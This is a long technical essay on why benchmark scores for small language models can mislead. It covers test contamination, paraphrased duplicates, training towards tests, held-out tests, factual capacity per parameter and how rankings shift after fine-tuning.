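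Ettinger and colleagues measured the effect by repeating the 100-billion-token midtraining run with the contaminated data left in. Scores on DROP, SQuAD and MATH were substantially lower without contamination. Some of that difference may come from the loss of legitimate training material, since the tool removed practice questions from the training sets as well as the test questions. Scores on a set of difficult LeetCode programming problems stayed close to zero in both runs.

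GSM8K had leaked completely into Olmo 3's candidate data, but the model did better on it without the leak. A cached dataset also put GSM8K's test questions into the last stage of training for Marin's 32-billion-parameter model, which then scored 54.7%, about 22 points below the weakest other model in the comparison. The leaked solutions were in plain text, while the evaluation program's examples marked each calculation with special brackets. Marin concluded that the model had learned the leaked version so strongly that the unfamiliar brackets hurt its performance. It did much better with prompts in the leaked format.

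After Marin repeated the stage with different mathematics data and better shuffling, the GSM8K score rose to 69.1%. The MATH score also rose, from 10.4% to 15.3%. Marin had no reason to think MATH had leaked, so removing the leak was probably not the only cause of the gains.

Leaked test questions may distort comparisons between models of 1 to 3 billion parameters less than comparisons between larger models. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports that the same number of copies of the MATH test lowers loss more for larger models than for smaller ones. But when a small model trains on many trillions of tokens, its data may also contain more copies.

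Models with private data cannot be checked in this way, but Qwen2.5 shows possible signs of contamination. Given the opening of a question from a mathematics benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word and then solved it, while Llama 3.1 8B did neither. If smaller Qwen2.5 models memorised similar material, that could explain part of their lead in mathematics over SmolLM2 and Olmicro.

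### Paraphrased questions

Matching word sequences fails completely when someone rewrites the question. Suppose that a test contains this problem:

"A farmer packs 96 eggs into boxes that hold 12 eggs each and sells every box for 3 dollars. How much money does the farmer earn?"

The training data might contain this one:

"One carton takes a dozen eggs and costs $3. What will 96 eggs bring in?"

The two have the same solution but share at most two consecutive words. Arena, known for its chatbot rankings, proposed using a language model to judge such pairs and found that public training data overlapped significantly with common tests.

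In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's data on a larger scale. They searched all of the tuning data and 1% of the pretraining and midtraining data, using embeddings to find likely matches and a language model to judge them. They counted a training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test problem. By this definition, every MBPP problem and 76% of problems from the competitive programming site CodeForces had at least one duplicate. Searching for 13-word overlaps caught only 0.1% of the MBPP duplicates and 6.1% of the CodeForces ones, and Ai2's procedure caught about as many.

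The MBPP result is less alarming than it may seem, because the test includes routine tasks, such as flattening a nested list, that thousands of programmers have written code for. A model could hardly learn Python without seeing such code, and most people would consider that part of learning the language. The result reflects a weakness in the test as much as in the data, since MBPP contains little that is new to any model trained on a lot of code.

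Their training experiments provide stronger evidence. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the problems in MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, and accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the unseen half. When they mixed in duplicates at the rate they estimate for real training data, 4 in 10,000, accuracy on the unseen problems still rose by 10 to 11 points. Accuracy on a related test stayed flat, so the model seems to have improved at MuSR rather than at reasoning in general.

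These results also call for caution. Olmo 3 scored near chance on the related test from the start, so a real improvement might not have shown up in its score. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, wrote the worked solutions for the main fine-tuning experiments, and better teacher models gave larger gains. The search also found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's actual data. The experiment shows what such duplicates could do, but not that they inflated any published score.

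### Training towards the test

A developer can also raise a score without leaked questions by training on material that resembles the test. SmolLM2's last training stage included about 200 million tokens derived from GSM8K's official training questions. This is legitimate, since those questions exist for training, but it gives SmolLM2 practice in the kind of problem GSM8K tests. Olmo 3's midtraining contained far more of this material. Its largest mathematics source has 10.7 billion tokens, much of it made from new problems based on GSM8K's training set. In a trial, training on 5 billion tokens from that source raised the GSM8K score by 38 points.

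Training on data that imitates one benchmark can lower scores on another. In Ai2's trials, 1.15 billion tokens of TinyMATH, which imitates the MATH benchmark, lowered the MMLU score by about 2 points, while almost 7 billion tokens of ordinary web pages from FineMath-4+ left it roughly unchanged.

Training data in the same format as a test can also raise scores on that test. For Olmo 3, Ai2 had GPT-4o mini turn Reddit discussions of academic subjects into multiple-choice questions. Adding them to a trial run raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, from 55.6% to 58.8%, but scores for written answers and mathematics fell slightly. Ai2 kept only the questions and answers from Nvidia's five kinds of synthetic text, because the other four gave worse results than natural web pages.

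When tuning SmolLM2, Hugging Face generated instructions with precise constraints like those in IFEval. It then removed examples that overlapped with the test, which cut the collection from 56,300 to 36,000. After training on the remaining examples, SmolLM2 scored 9 points higher than Qwen on IFEval.

Choices about the mixture can also tailor training data to the tests, though more subtly. Ben Allal and colleagues increased the share of DCLM partway through SmolLM2's training because it helped on multiple-choice MMLU. Ai2 and Marin choose their proportions using formulas fitted to predict test results. Filters that reward textbook-like pages or worked solutions at school level also favor data suited to the tests, even before the developer has looked at any scores.

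In 2024 Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues called this kind of preparation "training on the test task". They found that newer models scored higher on MMLU and GSM8K than older ones trained with the same compute. This advantage largely disappeared when they fine-tuned all the models on the same practice material before testing, so much of the apparent progress had come from better preparation for the tests.

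Training a model on tasks like those in a test isn't cheating, since a model that learns to solve school mathematics problems is useful to people who need them solved. But it makes comparisons misleading when one model has had much more of this training than another. The fairest remedy is probably to give every model the same task training before testing, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did. Developers of small models rarely do this, though Luo and colleagues fine-tuned their Puro-2B variants on the same data for this reason.

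### Fresh tests

Another way to check for memorisation is to write new questions. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI released results on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 arithmetic problems that people wrote to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Several models did noticeably worse on the new problems, and Microsoft's phi family and Mistral's models were among the clearest cases. The leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. The phi models still solved many of the new problems, so they had learned some arithmetic, but their GSM8K scores overstated how much. Their lower scores on the new problems could reflect leaked questions or synthetic exercises that resembled the test.

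Scale Labs later had people, instead of software, read the models' final answers for its GSM1k leaderboard. Every score rose, some sharply, because the software had marked down correct answers that were in the wrong format. Those results predate SmolLM2 and its successors.

A newer test, GSM Symbolic, rewrites GSM8K problems with different names and numbers, and some versions add extra steps. Ettinger and colleagues report that OLMo 2 7B, which was trained on problems modelled on GSM8K, beats Llama 3.1 8B by 10.7 points on GSM8K but only 3.7 on GSM Symbolic. The harder problems compress all the scores, which explains some of the drop in its lead. But OLMo 2 also falls further behind Gemma 2 9B, from 1.4 points on GSM8K (67.1% against 68.5%) to more than 6 on GSM Symbolic.

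### Held-out tests

Developers often address these concerns by setting some tests aside until the model is finished. Ai2 held out four for Olmo 3, including DeepMind Math for mathematics and LBPP for code. The table compares them with the tests Ai2 used during development. Gaperon 8B is another fully open model.

| Model | Mathematics, development | Mathematics, held out | Code, development | Code, held out |
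|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 54.7 | 23.7 | 30.7 | 17.1 |
| Marin 8B | 39.6 | 20.2 | 21.4 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.9 | 24.1 | 21.2 | 9.1 |
| Gaperon 8B | 16.9 | 34.1 | 16.1 | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.7 | 32.8 | 41.0 | 22.1 |

In code, Olmo 3 leads Llama by 9.5 points on the development tests and 8 on the held-out test. In mathematics, its lead of almost 18 points on the development tests disappears on the held-out test, DeepMind Math. This would be expected if much of Olmo 3's progress came from training on problems like those in GSM8K and MATH. However, Gaperon has by far the lowest development score in mathematics and the highest held-out score in the table, so DeepMind Math may also favor a narrow skill or familiarity with its type of problem. One held-out test is not enough to determine the cause.

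Holding out a test stops developers from adjusting the model to its score, but the questions can still appear in the training data. A held-out test may also overlap with one the developers monitored. MMLU-Pro, for example, took many of its questions from MMLU, which Hugging Face monitored closely while training SmolLM2.

Of the three tests that Hugging Face held out for SmolLM2, only TriviaQA shows it ahead of Qwen2.5-1.5B by more than noise could explain.

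## What benchmark parity leaves out: breadth, factual recall and later training

Olmicro 2.7B and SmolLM3 tie on OlmoBaseEval, but equal base scores don't guarantee equal performance on obscure facts, on subjects the benchmark doesn't cover, or after further training. Users may ask about such facts and subjects, and they nearly always use a version that a developer has trained further.

### Material outside the training data

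In an extreme case of curation, *LittleLearner* (Li, Zeller and colleagues, 2026) filtered FineWeb-Edu down to material taught in American schools up to fifth grade, when pupils are about 11. The pipeline combined data on when people usually learn each word, classifiers trained on a large model's grades, and a rule that dropped any page with algebraic notation. It was deliberately strict, and on texts of known grade level it removed all the advanced ones but kept only about 35% of the elementary ones. The final corpus has 88 billion tokens, about 7% of FineWeb-Edu.

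Li and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.3 and 5 billion parameters on this filtered corpus, and a control model of each size on unfiltered FineWeb-Edu. On elementary mathematics, the smallest filtered model beat its control, while the larger filtered models and their controls performed about equally. Li and colleagues suggest that learning algebra and calculus leaves the small control model with less capacity for elementary mathematics. A test that stopped at fifth grade would therefore make the filtered data look at least as good as the broader data.

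The filtered models fell far behind on harder problems. The larger ones did somewhat better on sixth- and seventh-grade mathematics, which still overlaps with elementary arithmetic, but all three sizes failed at eighth-grade mathematics. Even with 1,024 attempts per problem, the 5-billion-parameter model solved fewer than half as many eighth-grade problems as its control. The same model described Schrödinger's cat as "a cat with two faces" when asked about it.

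Li and colleagues then tried to extend the filtered 5-billion-parameter model's abilities through later training. They fine-tuned it and its control, then applied reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is trained to favor the kinds of attempt that succeed. Both models improved on elementary problems, but the control gained much more on harder ones, which widened the gap. Neither including advanced problems in the reinforcement learning nor putting worked examples in the prompt made any difference to the filtered model.

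Ordinary curation is much milder than the filtering in this experiment. FineWeb-Edu and DCLM make some subjects rarer but don't try to remove them. Additional later training might also have helped the filtered model. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to count on later training to restore what a filter removed.

### Corpora with opposite strengths

Two corpora can also rank differently on different tests even when nothing was deliberately left out of either. In *Different Corpora, Different Skills*, Vaira, Chavales and Nugues (2026) compared the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* with BabyLM 2026, a mixture that includes speech to children, dialogue and simple Wikipedia articles. They trained models with the same architectures and settings on 10 million and 37 million words from each.

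BLiMP tests grammatical judgement by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to two similar sentences. Entity Tracking describes a series of changes, such as objects moving between boxes, and tests whether the model can identify the final state. The models in the table have 58 million parameters and also learned from larger teacher models trained on the same text.

| Training text | BLiMP | Entity Tracking |
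|---|---|---|
| Britannica, 10 million words | 64.7 | 37.1 |
| BabyLM, 10 million words | 71.8 | 14.8 |
| Britannica, 37 million words | 66.0 | 21.8 |
| BabyLM, 37 million words | 76.3 | 17.1 |

Across all the model types and two random seeds, models trained on BabyLM scored higher than those trained on Britannica in all 20 matched comparisons on BLiMP, but the Britannica models scored higher in 18 of 20 on Entity Tracking. A plain average of the two tests would put Britannica first at 10 million words and BabyLM first at 37 million.

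The grammar result is much more solid than the Entity Tracking result. Most of the Entity Tracking scores are close to the 20% that guessing would get, and the Britannica model got worse when trained on more text. The size of Britannica's lead also varied a lot between seeds. Vaira and colleagues suggest that long encyclopedia articles may suit the test because they stay on one subject and keep referring back to it. Better knowledge of the world doesn't explain the lead, since models trained on the two corpora were practically tied on a test of that.

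These models were trained on less than a ten-thousandth of SmolLM2's token budget, and the choice of corpus may have unusually large effects at that scale. But SmolLM2's own data trials showed a similar pattern, in which models trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on exam questions and those trained on DCLM did better on everyday knowledge.

### How many facts fit in a parameter

A model's size limits how many facts it can store. Researchers usually estimate this limit with invented data, because they can calculate exactly how much information it contains. A fact with $m$ equally likely values carries $\log_2 m$ bits, so a birthplace drawn at random from 200 cities carries about 7.6 bits.

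In 2024 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on made-up biographies with random birth dates, universities and employers. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each biography appeared around 1,000 times in training, but only about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. In 2025 John Morris and colleagues used random strings and estimated that models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. The 2-bit and 3.6-bit figures don't necessarily conflict, since reproducing a string is a different task from answering a question about a person.

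If a model with $N$ parameters stores $c$ bits in each, the number of facts it can hold is at most

$$F \approx \frac{cN}{\log_2 m}$$

If each parameter stores $c = 2$ bits and each fact takes 10 bits, Olmicro 2.7B could hold about 540 million facts, SmolLM3 600 million and Qwen3-4B 800 million. The real numbers must be lower, because the models also use the same parameters for grammar, arithmetic and code.

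By this estimate, Olmicro and SmolLM3 have similar capacity, but SmolLM3's longer training probably repeated each fact more often. If their corpora were alike, a fact that appeared 1,000 times in SmolLM3's 11.2 trillion tokens would appear about 470 times in Olmicro's 5.27 trillion, which should still be enough to learn it well. A fact that appeared 100 times would appear about 47 times, and Olmicro might well not learn it. Training on fewer tokens is therefore most likely to hurt recall of fairly rare facts.

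Filtering can partly make up for this. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained models on data in which seven eighths of the tokens came from biographies that appeared only once. This cut how much the models stored about people who appeared 100 times by a factor of about 20. Removing the one-off biographies would clearly improve recall of the other people. However, those biographies contain rare facts, so filtering them out improves recall of common facts partly by giving up on rare ones. Rewriting useful pages in several ways partly avoids this trade-off, because it repeats their facts without discarding other pages, but the extra text uses up training tokens.

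### Rare facts

When a small model gets an obscure question wrong, it may have lacked the capacity to store the answer, or the answer may have appeared too rarely in its training data.

Some experiments isolate the effect of data. In 2023 Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues counted the training documents relevant to each question in a large trivia set. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of questions with around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those with around 10,000. Because common facts might be easier, they also retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model without the relevant documents for some of the questions. Its accuracy on those questions fell, even though its size hadn't changed.

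In the LittleLearner experiments, Li and colleagues divided science questions from Jeopardy according to whether the elementary curriculum covered them. The filtered model did much worse on questions outside the curriculum, while a control model of the same size did about equally well on both groups. SYNTH's 13-billion-parameter model was similarly weak on topics outside the Wikipedia articles its training data was based on.

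The effect of size is harder to isolate because developers usually train their larger models on more tokens as well. OpenAI's SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, many of them obscure. Google reports the following SimpleQA scores for its tuned Gemma 3 models.

| Model | Training tokens | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 2T | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4T | 4.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12T | 6.3 |
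| Gemma 3 27B | 14T | 10.0 |

From 12 to 27 billion parameters, the score rose by more than half while the token budget rose by only a sixth, so model size probably accounts for most of the gain. The gains between the smaller models reflect both size and token budget. A 4-billion-parameter model that gets 96% of these questions wrong is a poor source of obscure facts, even if its MMLU score is high.

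The main comparisons between SmolLM, Olmicro and Qwen models include no test built around rare facts. SmolLM2's 16-point lead over Qwen2.5-1.5B on TriviaQA is good evidence that it recalls fairly well-known facts better, but the two models could still be equally bad at obscure ones. Olmicro's small lead over SmolLM3 on open-answer questions comes from a group of tests that includes reading comprehension, where the model can get the answer from the passage instead of recalling it.

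How much factual recall matters depends on the application. In 2023 Alex Mallen and colleagues found that larger models mainly improved on questions about popular subjects, whereas looking up relevant passages helped most with questions about unpopular ones. A small model connected to a search tool can get by with fewer memorised facts, but it needs to read well and recognise when to search.

### Rankings after tuning

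Later training can change a small model's scores by more than base models usually differ. According to oaoage, Olmicro 2.7B gained about 40 points on MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of MATH, rising from 37.4% to 77.3% when Ai2 applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The base versions of SmolLM2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B differed by 23 points on the full MATH test.

The size of the gain suggests that Olmicro's base score greatly understated what the model could learn with a little further training. Pretraining and midtraining probably contributed a lot to the gain, if reinforcement learning mostly strengthens abilities that the data already covered, as in the LittleLearner experiments. Ai2 reports that even the smallest Olmicro models improved substantially at mathematical reasoning.

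None of this shows how Olmicro would rank against SmolLM3 or Qwen2.5-3B after the same training. To find out, Ai2 would have to apply the same reinforcement learning to all three. Outsiders can't easily do this because, according to Park's *Olmicro*, Ai2 has released only the base models, not the tuned models or the code for tuning them.

Giving every model the same later training wouldn't necessarily preserve the base ranking either, because base benchmarks don't directly measure how well a model will respond to that training. *OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that Llama and Qwen base models respond very differently to reinforcement learning, especially on reasoning tasks, and investigates midtraining as a way to change that response.

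Base scores misled Ai2 when it was developing OLMo 2 1B, which beat Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K after tuning. The model's base scores were unremarkable, and natolambert recalls that the team thought it had to keep changing the pretraining recipe, not realising that the base model was already good enough. Base scores would also have misled a developer choosing whether to tune SmolLM2 or Qwen2.5-1.5B, because the two models' order on MMLU-Pro reversed after tuning.

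Architecture may also affect how a model performs after tuning. The base version of Olmo Hybrid 7B led Olmo 3 7B in all five groups of tests after midtraining, but Skila AI, a news site, describes its results after tuning as more mixed, even though Ai2 used similar methods for both models. Olmicro uses the same kind of recurrent layers, so tuning might also change its tie with SmolLM3, in favor of either model.

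The best evidence that a base ranking can survive comes from Puro-2B. Luo and colleagues took the version trained on randomly ordered text and the one that combined quality ordering with checkpoint averaging, which had scored 1.8 points higher, and fine-tuned both in three ways:

- On training data based on GSM8K, the ordered version reached higher GSM8K accuracy in repeated runs.
- On a mixture of mathematics and code, with some earlier data mixed back in to limit forgetting, it again did better on GSM8K in repeated runs.
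- On Tulu 3, a broad collection of instructions and answers, it did better both at following instructions and on general abilities.

The comparison is careful, but it doesn't isolate the effect of data order, because the learning-rate schedule and the averaging also changed. The two models were also much more alike than SmolLM3 and Olmicro are. It seems reasonable to trust a ranking of base models when they differ in one part of the training recipe, and to trust it much less when they come from different developers and were trained on different amounts of exam-style questions and worked reasoning.

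### Can longer pretraining make a model harder to tune?

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that extra pretraining can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning, contrary to the usual assumption that extra tokens do no harm even if they bring little benefit. The researchers fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an early Ai2 model, on the same instruction data. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens, but the tuned versions did not. After tuning on a dataset from Anthropic, the 3-trillion-token model scored about 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and 2% lower on ARC than the 2.3-trillion-token model. Overall, it did about as well as a checkpoint trained on half as many tokens.

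Catastrophic overtraining, in which longer pretraining makes a model perform worse after fine-tuning, appeared in OLMo-1B beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens but not in OLMo-7B, at least up to 3 trillion. When the models were tuned to handle images, longer pretraining continued to improve image tasks, while some text scores fell.

Springer and colleagues attribute the effect to the model's growing sensitivity to changes in its parameters. Fine-tuning changes the parameters to teach the model something new, which also damages some of what it learned before. A change of the same size does more damage after longer pretraining. At first the base model improves faster than this damage grows, but later the improvements become too small to make up for it.

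They work this out mathematically for a simple linear network that learns the features of its data one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Adding random noise to the parameters stands in for fine-tuning. If the network has dimension $d$, the noise has size $\gamma$ and the $n$th feature has strength $\sigma_n$, then learning that feature changes the loss after the noise by at least

$$2d\gamma^2\sigma_n - \sigma_n^2$$

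The first term is the extra damage from noise, and the second is the benefit of learning the feature. The damage exceeds the benefit whenever $\sigma_n < 2d\gamma^2$. Since later features are weaker, training eventually reaches a point where each new feature does more harm than good, and it reaches that point sooner when the changes to the parameters are larger.

The OLMo-1B results alone are fairly weak evidence. The drops of 2% to 3% are small, given that ARC scores for a model of this size can vary by 1.7 points between late checkpoints. All the checkpoints also came from one training run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had been trained on more tokens and had a lower learning rate. Either difference could have made them more fragile.

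Springer and colleagues removed the second problem by training separate models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. Sensitivity still grew with the number of tokens. When they chose the best learning rate for each fine-tuning task, long pretraining still made a 30-million-parameter model worse at predicting ordinary web text after tuning on GSM8K or Python code. On two classification tasks, it also worsened results on the task itself. A lower learning rate during fine-tuning can reduce the damage, but the model then learns less of the new task.

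Other researchers have attributed more of the problem to the pretraining learning rate. Kazuki Yano and colleagues trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and found that those whose learning rate never fell did worse before fine-tuning but better after it. Albert Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues (2025) studied quantization, which saves memory by storing parameters less precisely and so changes them slightly. They attributed the damage largely to the falling learning rate, not to the number of tokens. If that also holds for fine-tuning, developers could avoid much of the problem by changing the learning rate schedule, without training on fewer tokens. However, the falling learning rate doesn't fully explain the small-scale experiments by Springer and colleagues, in which the schedule always ended at zero and sensitivity still grew.

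If the token count does matter, training on fewer tokens has a benefit beyond saving compute. OLMo-1B started to get worse at roughly 2,100 tokens per parameter, while OLMo-7B's training ended at only about 430. Olmicro 2.7B trained on about 2,000 tokens per parameter, SmolLM3 on 3,700 and SmolLM2 on 6,500. By this measure, Olmicro would be near the point where OLMo-1B started to get worse, and the other two would be well past it.

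There is no good reason to expect the same threshold for every model, because it depends on how far fine-tuning moves the parameters, and probably on the data and architecture. SmolLM2 improved by 18 points on GSM8K after tuning, so its long pretraining didn't prevent it from learning. A version trained on fewer tokens might have improved more, but nobody has published that comparison.

Olmicro's intermediate checkpoints allow a better test. A researcher could take checkpoints from several points in the 2.7-billion-parameter model's pretraining run, train each one briefly while lowering the learning rate to zero, and then fine-tune them all on the same data.
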